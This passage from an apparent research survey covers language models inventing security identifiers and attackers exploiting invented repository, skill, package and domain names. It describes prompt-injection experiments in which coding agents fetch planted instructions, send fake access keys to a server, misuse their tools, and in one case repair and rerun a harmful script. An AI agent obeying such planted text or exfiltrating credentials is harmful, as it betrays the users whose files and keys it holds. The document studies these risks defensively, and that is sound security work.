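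| Model | Precision, IoCs | Precision, techniques | Recall, techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 28% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 85% | 35% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 88% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 69% | 18% | 14% |

Between 12 and 31% of the extracted IoCs were therefore wrong. Chen and colleagues do not break these errors down, but they give an example in which a model took a string beginning "96ad4e" from an article and listed it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. The string was a commit ID, which the version-control system Git assigns to a saved change in a program's code.

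A format check cannot catch this error, because Git commit IDs are normally SHA-1 hashes too. Both are 40 characters long and use only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Searching a malware database for the commit ID would find nothing, but so would searching for the hash of a brand-new malicious file. The surrounding text shows the difference, for example if the string appears in a link to a code repository.

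Models have more trouble extracting indicators that are hidden in code. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) hid IP addresses in 336 JavaScript programs and disguised each program in 12 increasingly difficult ways, from simple encoding to encryption with the key left in the code. They asked models from five companies whether an address was present and, if so, what it was. The models often succeeded against light disguises, such as renamed variables or Base64 encoding, but did much worse once the address was encrypted.

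The researchers allowed "NO" and "DON'T KNOW" as answers, so a model that could not read the code did not have to make up an address. Abdullah and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in a fixed form without such options.

A system can also be designed so that the model has no chance to invent identifiers. In *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026), ordinary pattern-matching software collected IP addresses and domains from web pages, and the models only had to judge whether each one was an indicator of compromise. Two Gemini models recognised most of the malicious ones but did badly on the harmless ones. Every item came from a web page, so the models' errors were all wrong labels. Someone who loaded the results into a firewall could block a legitimate website that a report had only mentioned.

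### Technique IDs

All four models that Chen and colleagues tested did far worse on techniques than on IoCs, although both tasks used published articles. This is probably because an article usually prints an IP address or hash in full but may describe an attacker's behaviour without giving the ATT&CK ID. The model then has to interpret the behaviour and supply the ID from memory.

The paper's example of a technique error is "T1556.004: Bypass User Account Control". T1556.004 was the right ID, but its name is "Modify Authentication Process: Network Device Authentication". Bypassing User Account Control, the Windows prompt that appears before a program gets administrator rights, is a separate technique (T1548.002). The ID and the name both exist, so checking each on its own would miss the error, but comparing the ID with its official name would catch it. Software that reads only the ID would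 file the attack correctly, while an analyst who reads only the name would look for evidence on Windows computers instead of routers.

*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) tested both whether technique IDs exist and whether they are right. Its system turns threat reports into attack plans that defenders can run against their own networks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94.9% of the steps had a technique ID that exists in ATT&CK, but the techniques matched those in the original reports with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 60.5%. Some of the missing techniques had been absorbed into other steps of the plan. The IDs that failed the existence check may include some from other editions of ATT&CK, since the researchers checked against a single version.

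Other tests had similar results. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), three open models had F1 scores between 13 and 22%, and asking them to reason step by step made little difference. For *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4 a report on the hacking group Lyceum with the report's table of eight techniques removed. GPT-4 returned 11 technique IDs, only two of which were in the table. The researchers call IDs outside the table hallucinations, but such a table need not list every technique the report describes, so a few of the other nine may have been defensible.

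The widely used technique task in the benchmark CTIBench reveals little about invented IDs. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) states that the task's prompt includes the full list of valid IDs. A model that picks from the list may choose the wrong technique but will seldom name one that does not exist.

### Detection rules and exploit code

Models also put identifiers into rules for intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with known signs of attack. Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, had 27 open models write rules for one such system, Snort. The models received a description of a network, including its IP addresses, and the CVEs that affected its devices. Some runs also included proof-of-concept code for those CVEs. A syntax checker tested each rule and sent faulty ones back to the model to correct.

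The researchers counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address that was not in the network description, or if it referred to a CVE or proof of concept unrelated to those in the prompt. The hallucination rate was 2.81% without exploit code and 12.91% with it. Most of the errors involved IP addresses.

Di Filippo and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise. Exploit code makes the prompt much longer, from about 7,500 tokens (pieces of text) to more than 58,000 on average, so the model has more to confuse. The code may contain example addresses and ports, such as those of a test machine, which the model copies into the rule. It also encourages the model to write a more specific rule, which has more details to get wrong. They did not test the explanations separately. If copying is the main cause, many of these addresses are not strictly invented, because they come from the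 prompt but are wrong for this network. A rule with such an address would watch for traffic to or from a machine that the organisation doesn't have, and would raise no alert during a real attack.

Adding exploit code also raised the average share of rules with valid syntax from 67% to 75%, even though the content of the rules got worse.

Ten security specialists then judged rules written by the best model, DeepSeek-R1 70B. They considered 37.5% of the rules correct enough to adopt, even though the researchers had removed those with obvious hallucinations. One rule monitored port 22 for a program that runs on port 2222. Another had an alert message about password guessing over SSH, a remote login protocol, but checked for traffic from a file-sharing protocol.

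### Attribution and combining sources

Naming the attacker requires more inference than copying an address. Chen and colleagues had a model grade the written explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, using criteria that security experts helped refine. GPT-4o scored 1.5 for accuracy on who was behind an attack and 3.5 on how it happened, while o3-mini scored 3.7 and 4.6. The published scores for the fine-tuned GPT-4o are within 0.001 of o3-mini's on all six criteria, which suggests a copying error in the table.

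In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied how models fail when they have to combine evidence from several sources. They built practical scenarios from existing benchmarks and real threat data, and tested general models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 as well as models specialised for security. GPT-5 identified the right threat actor in 89% of cases, the right campaign in 71% and the right vulnerability in 65%.

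The failures fall into three types. Each percentage is a share of the whole dataset, but one case can belong to several types, so the percentages do not add up to a total failure rate.

| Failure | What happens | General models | Security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory knowledge | Sources disagree, or an old report conflicts with a newer one | 36% | 26% |
| Constrained generalisation | The threat is unlike those in the training data | 34% | 31% |
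| Spurious correlation | The model treats things that appear together as connected | 20% | 12% |

Spurious correlation produces the clearest errors with identifiers. In one case, GPT-5 received a monthly Microsoft security bulletin listing many CVEs and a threat report that cited only one of them, CVE-2021-34527 (PrintNightmare). It concluded that attackers had exploited all the CVEs in the bulletin in the same campaign. Every CVE ID was real and correctly described, and only the link to the campaign was false. In another case, a model attributed the 2023 attacks on the file-transfer program MOVEit to the group Silence because of a shared piece of malware, although later evidence pointed to another group, Cl0p.

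The shares are less certain than the examples. Four models assigned the failure types, and people checked only the cases where the models' labels differed or changed, less than 1.8% of the total. Three of the four models were also being tested. For some written answers, the researchers identified failures largely by how little the text resembled a reference answer, so a good answer worded differently might count as a failure.

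The newest models still have trouble when they must find the evidence themselves. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on raw records from 49 malware samples and five re-enacted attacks. The models separated malicious traces from harmless ones better than fixed rules did. But they found only a fraction of the indicators, and they also named techniques that the evidence did not support. All three models preserved an analyst's finished findings when they only had to convert those findings into a standard file format.

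### How the errors change with the input

When a model receives more of the answer, it has less to invent, but the remaining errors are harder to find with a lookup.

| What the model receives | Most common kind of error | Does an existence check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only an ID or a group's name | Made-up descriptions, and CVE IDs that do not belong to the group | Only if the ID itself is invented |
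| One report | A genuine string in the wrong role, such as a harmless domain listed as malicious | Rarely |
| Several sources | A false link between genuine items, such as a CVE and a campaign | No |

This ranking of errors is partly a matter of judgement, because few of the studies count nonexistent identifiers separately from misplaced ones. Technique IDs fall between the first two rows, since the behaviour comes from the report but the ID comes from the model's memory. Detection rules resemble the last row when the prompt mixes a network description with exploit code written for a different machine.

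### From benchmark errors to harm

A precision score gives every error the same weight. A commit ID listed as a malware hash and a harmless IP address in a blocklist each count as one wrong indicator, although blocking the address can do far more damage.

The test inputs may also differ from those in real work. Few people would type a random CVE number into ChatGPT, so although it described 97% of them credibly, this does not mean that 97% of real queries produce a false advisory. The finding matters more if a user asks ChatGPT to explain a number from another model's report.

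Whether an error causes harm also depends on who sees it before anyone acts on it. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners who produce and share threat intelligence, and only three used language models for that work. In the study of detection rules, the specialists caught many faults, but the four most experienced were harsher than the rest, giving negative verdicts in 11 of 16 judgements. A less experienced reviewer, or an agent allowed to deploy rules itself, might have let more faults through.

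None of these studies traced whether an error reached a working firewall, ticket or patch schedule. To estimate harm, an organisation would have to record which model-written identifiers passed review, what its systems did with them and how long it took someone to notice any errors. It would also have to count the real indicators a model missed, which leave no false entry to find.

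## Attack experiments on agents that fetch what they name

The models in the experiments described so far produced only text, and a person or another program still had to act on it. An agent can run a command as soon as it writes one, so people may not get a chance to notice that a name looks wrong.

Agents also read what they download, usually to learn how to use it. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow a command in a document. Security researchers call planting such commands prompt injection. A malicious package does harm only when its code runs, but a planted instruction can be plain text because the agent can carry it out. The agent typically has a command line and access to the user's files, including any passwords or access keys stored there.

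An attacker who wants to plant instructions usually needs a way to reach the agent, such as an email to its user. When agents invent a name, the attacker can instead register it and wait for them to fetch the instructions.

### Invented repositories

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this attack HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. It works like slopsquatting, except that the attacker picks something that many people are asking their agents to fetch and plants harmful instructions under the name the agents invent for it. The team tested six programming assistants (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, Copilot Chat and Cline) and three personal assistants that carry out general tasks on a computer (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw).

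The programmers' assistants had to download repositories, which are project folders on the code-sharing site GitHub. A repository's address is its owner's username followed by the project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so the model has to supply the username.

The researchers first asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for download commands, without giving them any tools. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten popular repositories created in 2025, but in 0.9% for five famous repositories from 2013 to 2018. The models had probably seen the old projects in training but not the new ones. A model trained later would presumably know these ten, but not repositories that became popular after its own training.

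An attacker can't exploit most of these errors. Only 27% of the answers about recent repositories contained a username that nobody had registered. Many others named a real but unrelated GitHub user, and an outsider can't publish under that user's name. If that user has a project with the same name, the agent downloads the wrong code even without an attack.

### The effect of a web search

Error rates in finished products depended mostly on whether the agent searched the web before downloading. In one set of tests with Cursor CLI, Spira and colleagues collected 1,381 repository addresses from three models. When the agent searched first, 93.4% of the addresses were correct, compared with 0.9% when it didn't. The agents skipped the search in about a third of cases.

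Small changes in wording affected whether the agents searched. With one phrasing, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. With another phrasing of the same task, Gemini searched in 2% and Claude in 49%. A user cannot know which wording is safe for which model. For one repository, about half the answers were wrong even after a search, because its name clashed with another project's.

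Error rates depend on the product as well as the model. Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of runs, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong. In Cursor CLI, four of the six models had error rates between 1.5 and 8% on the same recent repositories. Updates can change these rates within months. With one model and one repository, a January 2026 version of Cursor CLI was wrong in 65 to 75% of runs. The April version was wrong in about 6% of runs for a plain request, but still in 90% when the request was worded differently.

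### From a wrong address to a harmful action

For the full attack, the researchers took another popular repository and registered the wrong address that models most often gave for it. According to the paper's ethics section, they put a harmless copy of the real project there and added the harmful instructions only on their own test machine. They ran 20 trials per set-up and counted how often the assistant fetched the copy and how often it then followed the instructions. In some trials, this meant running a script that looked for access keys (fakes planted for the test) and sent them to the researchers' server. In others, it meant misusing the agent's own tools, for example to send out a summary of the conversation.

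| Assistant | Fetched the copy (of 20) | Carried out the harmful action (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 | 4–5 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4–7 |
| Windsurf | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 |
| Cline | 11 | 9 |

Cursor and Gemini CLI have ranges because the researchers tried both kinds of action on them. The contents of the planted files never caused an assistant to refuse, even when the instructions were crude. One agent fixed an error in the harmful script and reran it until it worked.

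The table should not be read as a ranking of products, because the assistants used different models and 20 trials give only a rough estimate. A result of 7 out of 20, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 59%. Some assistants read the planted files only after the researchers asked an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

The choice of repository also favoured the attack. Across the six models without tools, a single wrong address made up an average of 57% of the answers for this project. For the ten recent repositories in the earlier test, the most common answer made up only 14 to 35%, and for some it was correct. An attacker who registered one name for a typical new project would probably catch far fewer agents.

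The "botnets" in the title are networks of hijacked computers under one person's control. The team predicts such networks but took over only its own machines.

### Invented skills

A skill is an add-on for an agent, usually a folder of written instructions and sometimes code. ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw, had more than 56,000 skills when Spira and colleagues ran their tests. Each skill has a display name for people and a separate identifier for installation. The researchers gave the assistant only the display name, so it had to work out the identifier.

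OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 trials with 14 skills. For one of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, four models chose the same unregistered identifier in 38 of 40 trials and never chose the correct one. The user had supplied a correct name and the agent altered it, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors. The researchers trace one common type of alteration to the marketplace's installation guide, which the agent reads before each install.

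The team chose the 14 skills to represent two kinds of naming problem it had already noticed, so the 91% is not the rate for an average skill.

Once a harmful skill was on the test machine, the assistants nearly always carried it out. The exception was OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex, which inspected the skill's scripts first and gave the researchers control of the command line in only four of ten trials. With the Claude models, this attack worked every time the skill was installed.

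Agents can also recommend skills that have never existed. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models repeated some invented skill names in up to 7.8 out of ten attempts, and that models from different companies invented the same ones. In its repetition test, the 500 most frequent names made up 57% of all invented recommendations. To check that the names were usable, the researchers published a harmless skill under one of them, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recommended it in an isolated test environment. The study provides some of the evidence on repetition for skills that is missing for package names in newer models.

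### The vendors' answers

Spira and colleagues reported their findings between February and May 2026, and most recipients treated the problem as someone else's responsibility. GitHub replied that registering an available name is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the models and agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ruled the report out of scope for their security bounty programmes, which exclude most problems with model output. Anthropic added that the assistants were other companies' products. Cursor's programme excludes prompt injection, and OpenClaw treats an installed skill as trusted by the user.

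Each reply is defensible on its own, but together they leave no one responsible for the invented name. Three respondents went further. Google filed a bug for its product team to assess, Cline said it would consider warnings, and ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk. ClawHub was considering reserving the riskiest names and making agents confirm a skill's details before installing it.

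ClawHub also objected that registering a name is not enough for an attack to succeed, because it scans skills and blocks malicious ones. The experiments could not test this, since everything the team published was harmless. The researchers cite other work that got past such scanners and a report of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. NanoClaw's developers argued instead that their assistant runs in a container, an isolated environment, so an attacker would get whatever the agent could see but not the rest of the computer.

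### Unclaimed names in llms.txt files

A web search helps only if the page it finds is correct. Websites publish llms.txt files to give AI agents a summary of the site and links to its documentation. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. Plug-ins had generated two thirds of them, so many site owners may never have read their own. According to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026), the specification provides no way to sign a file or prove who wrote it.

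Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and collected 8,265 such files, according to Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026). They found that 120 of the files, each on a different site, pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, counts 227 install commands in the 120 files.

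The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted the researchers' server. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. None of the three developers responded to requests for comment. At least one of the sites was already directing visitors to live malware.

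Here the agents copied the names from false references in the companies' own documentation rather than inventing them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* mentions both hallucinated and outdated documentation, so a model may have invented some of the names earlier, when it wrote the documentation.

In both cases, however, the agent installs whatever is registered under a name without checking that the right people registered it. Grounding would not have helped with the llms.txt files, because the agent took the name from what looked like an authoritative source. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said in an interview that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*).

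Dead references are an older problem. IBM's *Spooky action* cites research that found links on the web to more than 572,000 unregistered domains. A person who follows one sees an error page, or perhaps a suspicious site. An agent may run whatever it finds there, and may also copy the reference into new files. The invented npm name react-codeshift spread in a similar way, through instructions written for agents.

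This is stronger evidence of real exposure than the laboratory trials, because the researchers did not set up the agents or write their instructions. But the published figures omit how many agents read the files and installed nothing, so they give no failure rate. Even where an agent appears in the chain of programs, a person may have approved the command. The few dozen contacts are a poor basis for estimating a total, because they come from a handful of registered names observed briefly.

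### Invented web domains

Models invent web addresses too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting* in June 2026. The team gave two small models from 2025 a total of 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% of them led nowhere. Half of those were made-up pages on real websites, which only the site's owner could create.

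Unit 42 estimates that the addresses contain about 250,000 domains that anyone could register. This seems inconsistent with its own breakdown, in which only about 87,600 addresses had an unregistered main domain and the rest belonged to existing ones. The prompts were designed to exploit known weaknesses of models, so the rates do not represent ordinary use. However, TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* describes research by the internet security company Netcraft in which simply asking for a brand's login page produced unsafe addresses.

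Unit 42 considers agents the most serious target. A person who reaches a fake login page must still type a password, while an agent may act on the page's contents immediately. The team did not test this on any agent.

Unit 42 monitored whether anyone registered the invented domains. In five cases, someone registered the domain 23 to 51 days after the models produced it, and several of these domains then hosted fake shops, betting sites or a malicious app. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such domains, presents this as attackers exploiting the models' inventions. But most of the names were a brand plus a word such as "login" or "business", which a fraudster could easily think of without a model. In a sixth case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it. One attacker built a fake shop with an AI coding assistant, but no published evidence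 shows that the assistant suggested the domain or that any victim arrived through a model's answer. Comparing the invented domains with equally plausible brand-based names that the models had not produced would show whether attackers register the invented ones more often.

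## Field evidence on the registration and installation of invented packages

A complete slopsquatting attack has three steps: a model invents a package name, someone publishes harmful code under it, and the model's answer leads to its installation. Most field cases provide evidence of only one or two steps. Some researchers register an invented name themselves, with a harmless package, and count the downloads. Others find malware in a registry but usually have to guess why the attacker chose its name.

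### huggingface-cli

Willison (2024), in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented package names came up repeatedly. One of them was `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face has a command-line tool of that name, but users install it with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Nobody had registered `huggingface-cli` on PyPI, so Lanyado published a harmless package there in the winter of 2023–24.

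Willison reports 30,000 downloads of Lanyado's `huggingface-cli` package in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and describes their cause as unclear. Lanyado had also uploaded a dummy package with the meaningless name `blabladsa123` to estimate how many downloads came from automated systems. The control was sensible, but it can't separate people who followed a model's suggestion from people who knew the tool as huggingface-cli and guessed that the package had the same name.

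By February 2024, the installation instructions in the README for Alibaba's GraphTranslator project included the command `pip install huggingface-cli`, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Lanyado's package already existed by then, so the command ran without an error and Alibaba's developers had little reason to notice the mistake. Nobody has shown whether they got the command from a model, but people who had never used a model could still copy it from the README.

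### react-codeshift

Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the invented package name `react-codeshift` to a single change to a GitHub project on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 model-written skills, apparently without human review. At least two of them included instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`. The npx tool downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. The name combines those of two real packages for rewriting code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

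Other people then copied the skills. About 100 copies of the project kept the file in its original place, one user put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. When Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, registered the package name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories, none of them a major project.

The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to security scanners and to mirrors, which copy whole registries, and the rest to agents following the skills. The attribution to agents is plausible but rests on 12 downloads. Unlike the packages in the llms.txt experiment, this one was empty and did not record which program had installed it, so those downloads could also have come from people following the same instructions.

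Nobody was harmed. The case shows that a model's invention can spread through copying alone, without any model having to repeat it.

### unused-imports

An attacker published harmful code under the name `unused-imports`. Koi Security (2025) found the package in a campaign it named PhantomRaven, which began in August 2025 and consisted of 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Each package contained only a program that prints "Hello, world!" but listed a dependency at a web address outside npm. During installation, npm fetched the dependency from the attacker's server and ran it. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the code as stealing access tokens.

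Koi Security classifies the PhantomRaven campaign as slopsquatting because a model might suggest `unused-imports` instead of the real package, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. It published no test showing a model making this mistake. It also reports finding projects that had installed PhantomRaven packages on an AI's recommendation, but does not explain how it established that the recommendation came from an AI.

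The name `unused-imports` may also come from shorthand used in ESLint, the tool that the real package extends. ESLint lets users omit the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in its settings, so the short name correctly appears in many projects' settings files. A person could easily try to install the shorthand, and a model could learn it from the same files. Other names on Koi Security's list, such as `twilio-react` and `crowdstrike`, contain company names and look more like attempts at dependency confusion. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas considers real slopsquatting likely but concedes that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names."

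The attacker's purpose is also in dispute. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) reports 88 further packages from the same source. Many used a real package's name without its prefix. In March 2026 the packages' author told Misal and Raj that he or she had no malicious intent and that the data collected was meant to show organisations their weaknesses and support bug bounty reports. Misal and Raj softened their wording and now write that no secrets appear to have been stolen. They still object that the packages collected more data than a test needs, gave no sign of being research and came from more than 50 disposable accounts.

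Durnas reports that `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, over three months after OSV listed it as malware. Some of these downloads may have come from projects that already depended on it. By March the server that supplied the harmful code was offline, and npm has put the name on a security hold.

### What download counts can show

For *npx Confusion*, Eriksen (2026) registered 128 package names that appeared in npx commands in documentation and code but did not exist on npm. The packages had 121,539 downloads between July 2025 and January 2026. Eriksen found from them that every new version of an npm package gets 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and scanners, even if nobody uses it. If each package had one release, these automated downloads would account for about 7,700 to 12,800 of the total, so most of it probably reflects real use.

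Models did not invent most of these names. The three most popular, which account for 79% of the downloads, resemble the names of real tools whose packages are called something else. For example, people ran `npx openapi-generator-cli` when the package is `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`.

| Name | Downloads | Where the name came from |
|---|---|---|
| `openapi-generator-cli` | 48,356 in up to seven months | The name of a real tool |
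| `huggingface-cli` | 15,000 to 30,000 in about three months | Models, the name of a real tool and Alibaba's README |
| `unused-imports` | 233 in one week | Unclear |
| `react-codeshift` | 12 in the five days after release | Skills written by a model |

The names with the most downloads are those that people could also have guessed from the name of a real tool. The only name in the table that clearly originated with a model had very few downloads. One comparison can't establish a rule, but it suggests that a typical invented name would attract far fewer downloads than `huggingface-cli` did.

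Download counts also don't show how many people installed a package. An automated build system may fetch the same package every time it runs, so one misconfigured project could account for hundreds of downloads, and a company that keeps its own copy of a package may install it on many machines after a single download. Download counts don't show whether the code ran either, since some packages do nothing until a program imports them.

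References in documentation are also a poor indicator of how much a package is used. Eriksen found 126 npm packages that mentioned `git-scripts-pre-push`, but it had only 93 downloads, about what scanners alone would produce. No packages mentioned `mikro-orm-esm`, yet it had 314 downloads. The 237 repositories that contained `react-codeshift` are therefore weak evidence of how many agents ran it.

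### How often somebody registers an invented name

Churilov used registration dates, which are more reliable than download counts, to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI and the security company Socket a list of the names that all five models had invented. The next day, Churilov accidentally uploaded the list to a public repository, which made the test possible. The list stayed public until 7 November, and someone else's copy is still online.

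Churilov then compared the names on the list with invented names that had never been public, following a plan fixed before the registry checks began. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when a model produced them, 25 had been registered by 7 November, or about 1.1% in roughly six months. The rate was almost the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178).

The published and unpublished names differ in more than publication, because names that all five models invent tend to be more obvious. The main test therefore used only unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, and matched the two groups by name length and how often the names came up. None of the 87 published names in this test had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

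The test was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. With a normal registration rate of 1%, it could reliably detect an increase only if publication raised the rate to about 10.5%. An increase of 2.5 points, the top of the confidence interval, would more than triple a 1% rate. The number of people who saw the list is also uncertain. An archived copy had only 20 downloads, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a list circulated widely among attackers.

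Most of the 25 registrations remain unexplained:

- 22 are packages with files that Churilov did not inspect.
- One contained malware, which npm removed.
- One is an empty placeholder, whose publisher describes it as a name reservation.
- One, the only published name in the group, is an empty package. Churilov had printed its name in version 2 of the paper.

Some of the 22 may be ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same name. Estimating how many would require a control group of equally plausible names that no model had invented. Without one, the 1.1% can't be read as the share of names registered because of language models. The median registration came 89 days after the period began and the earliest came after 13 days, so nobody seems to have rushed to claim the names.

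Separate from the 2,282, the models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the experiment began, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Churilov calls them natural targets for slopsquatting, but npm now holds its 13 names with harmless placeholders, so an attacker can't simply register them again. PyPI can also block names, though it is not known whether it has blocked these ten.

The overlap may exist because attackers and models make the same plausible mistakes, such as omitting a prefix, or because models learned the names from pages about the malware. Either way, removing a malicious package does not stop models from recommending it.

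### A rough estimate per package mention

Models invent about 4% of the package names they mention, and somebody registered about 1.1% of the invented names within six months. Together, these rates suggest that about one package mention in 2,300 (0.04 × 0.011 = 0.00044) is an invented name that somebody registers within six months.

This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The multiplication assumes that models mention every invented name equally often, but in Churilov's data each of the 104 shared names came up about 26 times, while the other names averaged fewer than two mentions. Only one of the shared names was registered, so the true share of mentions could be lower than the estimate. A few registrations among the most common names would raise it sharply.

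A registered package is also not necessarily malicious. The estimate falls to about one mention in 57,000 if it includes only the one registration known to have contained malware. The real figure for malicious packages could lie between that and the estimate for all registered packages, depending on what the 22 uninspected packages contain.

It could even lie outside that range, because the calculation leaves out every name that was registered before the models ran. The estimate also covers only mentions, which may not lead to installations, because a developer may notice the mistake or the malicious package may already be gone when an agent tries to install it.

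### The August 2026 npm campaign

News reports have also applied the word "slopsquatting" to attacks that probably had nothing to do with invented names. In August 2026, somebody published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* used the term in its title, but its text described the names as either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News quoted this description when it covered the campaign, known as WEL1DROPPER after its downloader.

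Other companies soon found more packages. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846, and described names that combined terms such as `bigops` and `bnpl` with other words, which suggested that the attacker had generated them automatically. An attacker's invented name is useful for slopsquatting only if models also invent it, and neither company tested whether they did.

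CloudSEK (2026) later offered a better explanation. It examined 993 packages and found that their names copied the internal package names of one company, the Russian bank T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff. It could tie 850 of them to the bank by their prefixes alone, including 133 that begin with `dolyame`, the bank's brand for paying in instalments. Some names contain what appear to be paths to internal services, such as `sme.rko.conversionpayments.web`, which an outsider could hardly guess. OSV's *Malicious code in bigops-tinkoff-telephony-mock (npm)* (2026) records another package with `tinkoff` in its name.

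The malware's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Before it contacted the attacker's servers, it looked up the address of T-Bank's package server, which CloudSEK interprets as a check that it was running inside the bank's network. OpenSourceMalware had found the same address in the code but left open whether it was a decoy.

The campaign is therefore best classed as dependency confusion, aimed at the bank's own package managers. OpenSourceMalware suspects that it grew out of an earlier campaign called Moika. SafeDep (2026) found packages from that campaign with the version number 99.99.99, which is common in dependency confusion because some package managers select the highest version available. Attackers regularly use dependency confusion. In May, Microsoft (2026) described 33 npm packages that imitated internal packages from nine organisations' namespaces.

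CloudSEK found no evidence that anyone at T-Bank had installed one of the packages. The classification matters because dependency confusion and attacks that use names invented by models need different remedies. A filter for invented names would not have recognised these packages, but a company can prevent dependency confusion by configuring its package managers never to look for internal names on a public registry.

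A model trained on leaked company code could in principle suggest an internal package name to an outsider or an employee, which would combine the two attacks. No documented case of this seems to exist.

### PromptMink

The attackers behind PromptMink targeted language models by publishing working packages and trying to get coding agents to choose them, not by using invented names. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, and counts 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months.

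The campaign used two layers of packages. The outer packages, such as `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, offered real functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. Pezo thinks their long, flattering descriptions were meant to make them look like a perfect match to an agent searching for a tool. Each outer package depended on many popular packages and a few malicious ones, such as `@validate-sdk/v2`, which stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day. The outer package kept its reputation and needed only an update to point to the replacement.

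Pezo found two projects that had used the bait. In January 2026, an agent wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed for creating a cryptocurrency. In February, a change that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added the same package to an automated trading program. Pezo concludes that the packages have deceived agents more successfully than people. Two cases are weak evidence for that, and a co-author line does not show whether Claude or its user picked the package.

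Every package in this campaign would have passed both an existence check and a check for invented names. Calling the campaign slopsquatting would hide the fact that the model used a real package name correctly and still installed malware.

### Has anyone documented a complete attack?

The following table applies the three steps of slopsquatting to each case.

| Case | Did a model invent the name? | Was the package harmful? | Did anyone install it because of a model? |
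|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes | No | Probably |
| `react-codeshift` | Yes | No | Probably a few agents |
| `unused-imports` | Plausible but untested | Yes, though its author claims it was research | Unknown |
| Churilov's npm name with malware | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| August 2026 campaign | No evidence | Yes | No known installations |
| PromptMink | No | Yes | Probably, in at least one project |

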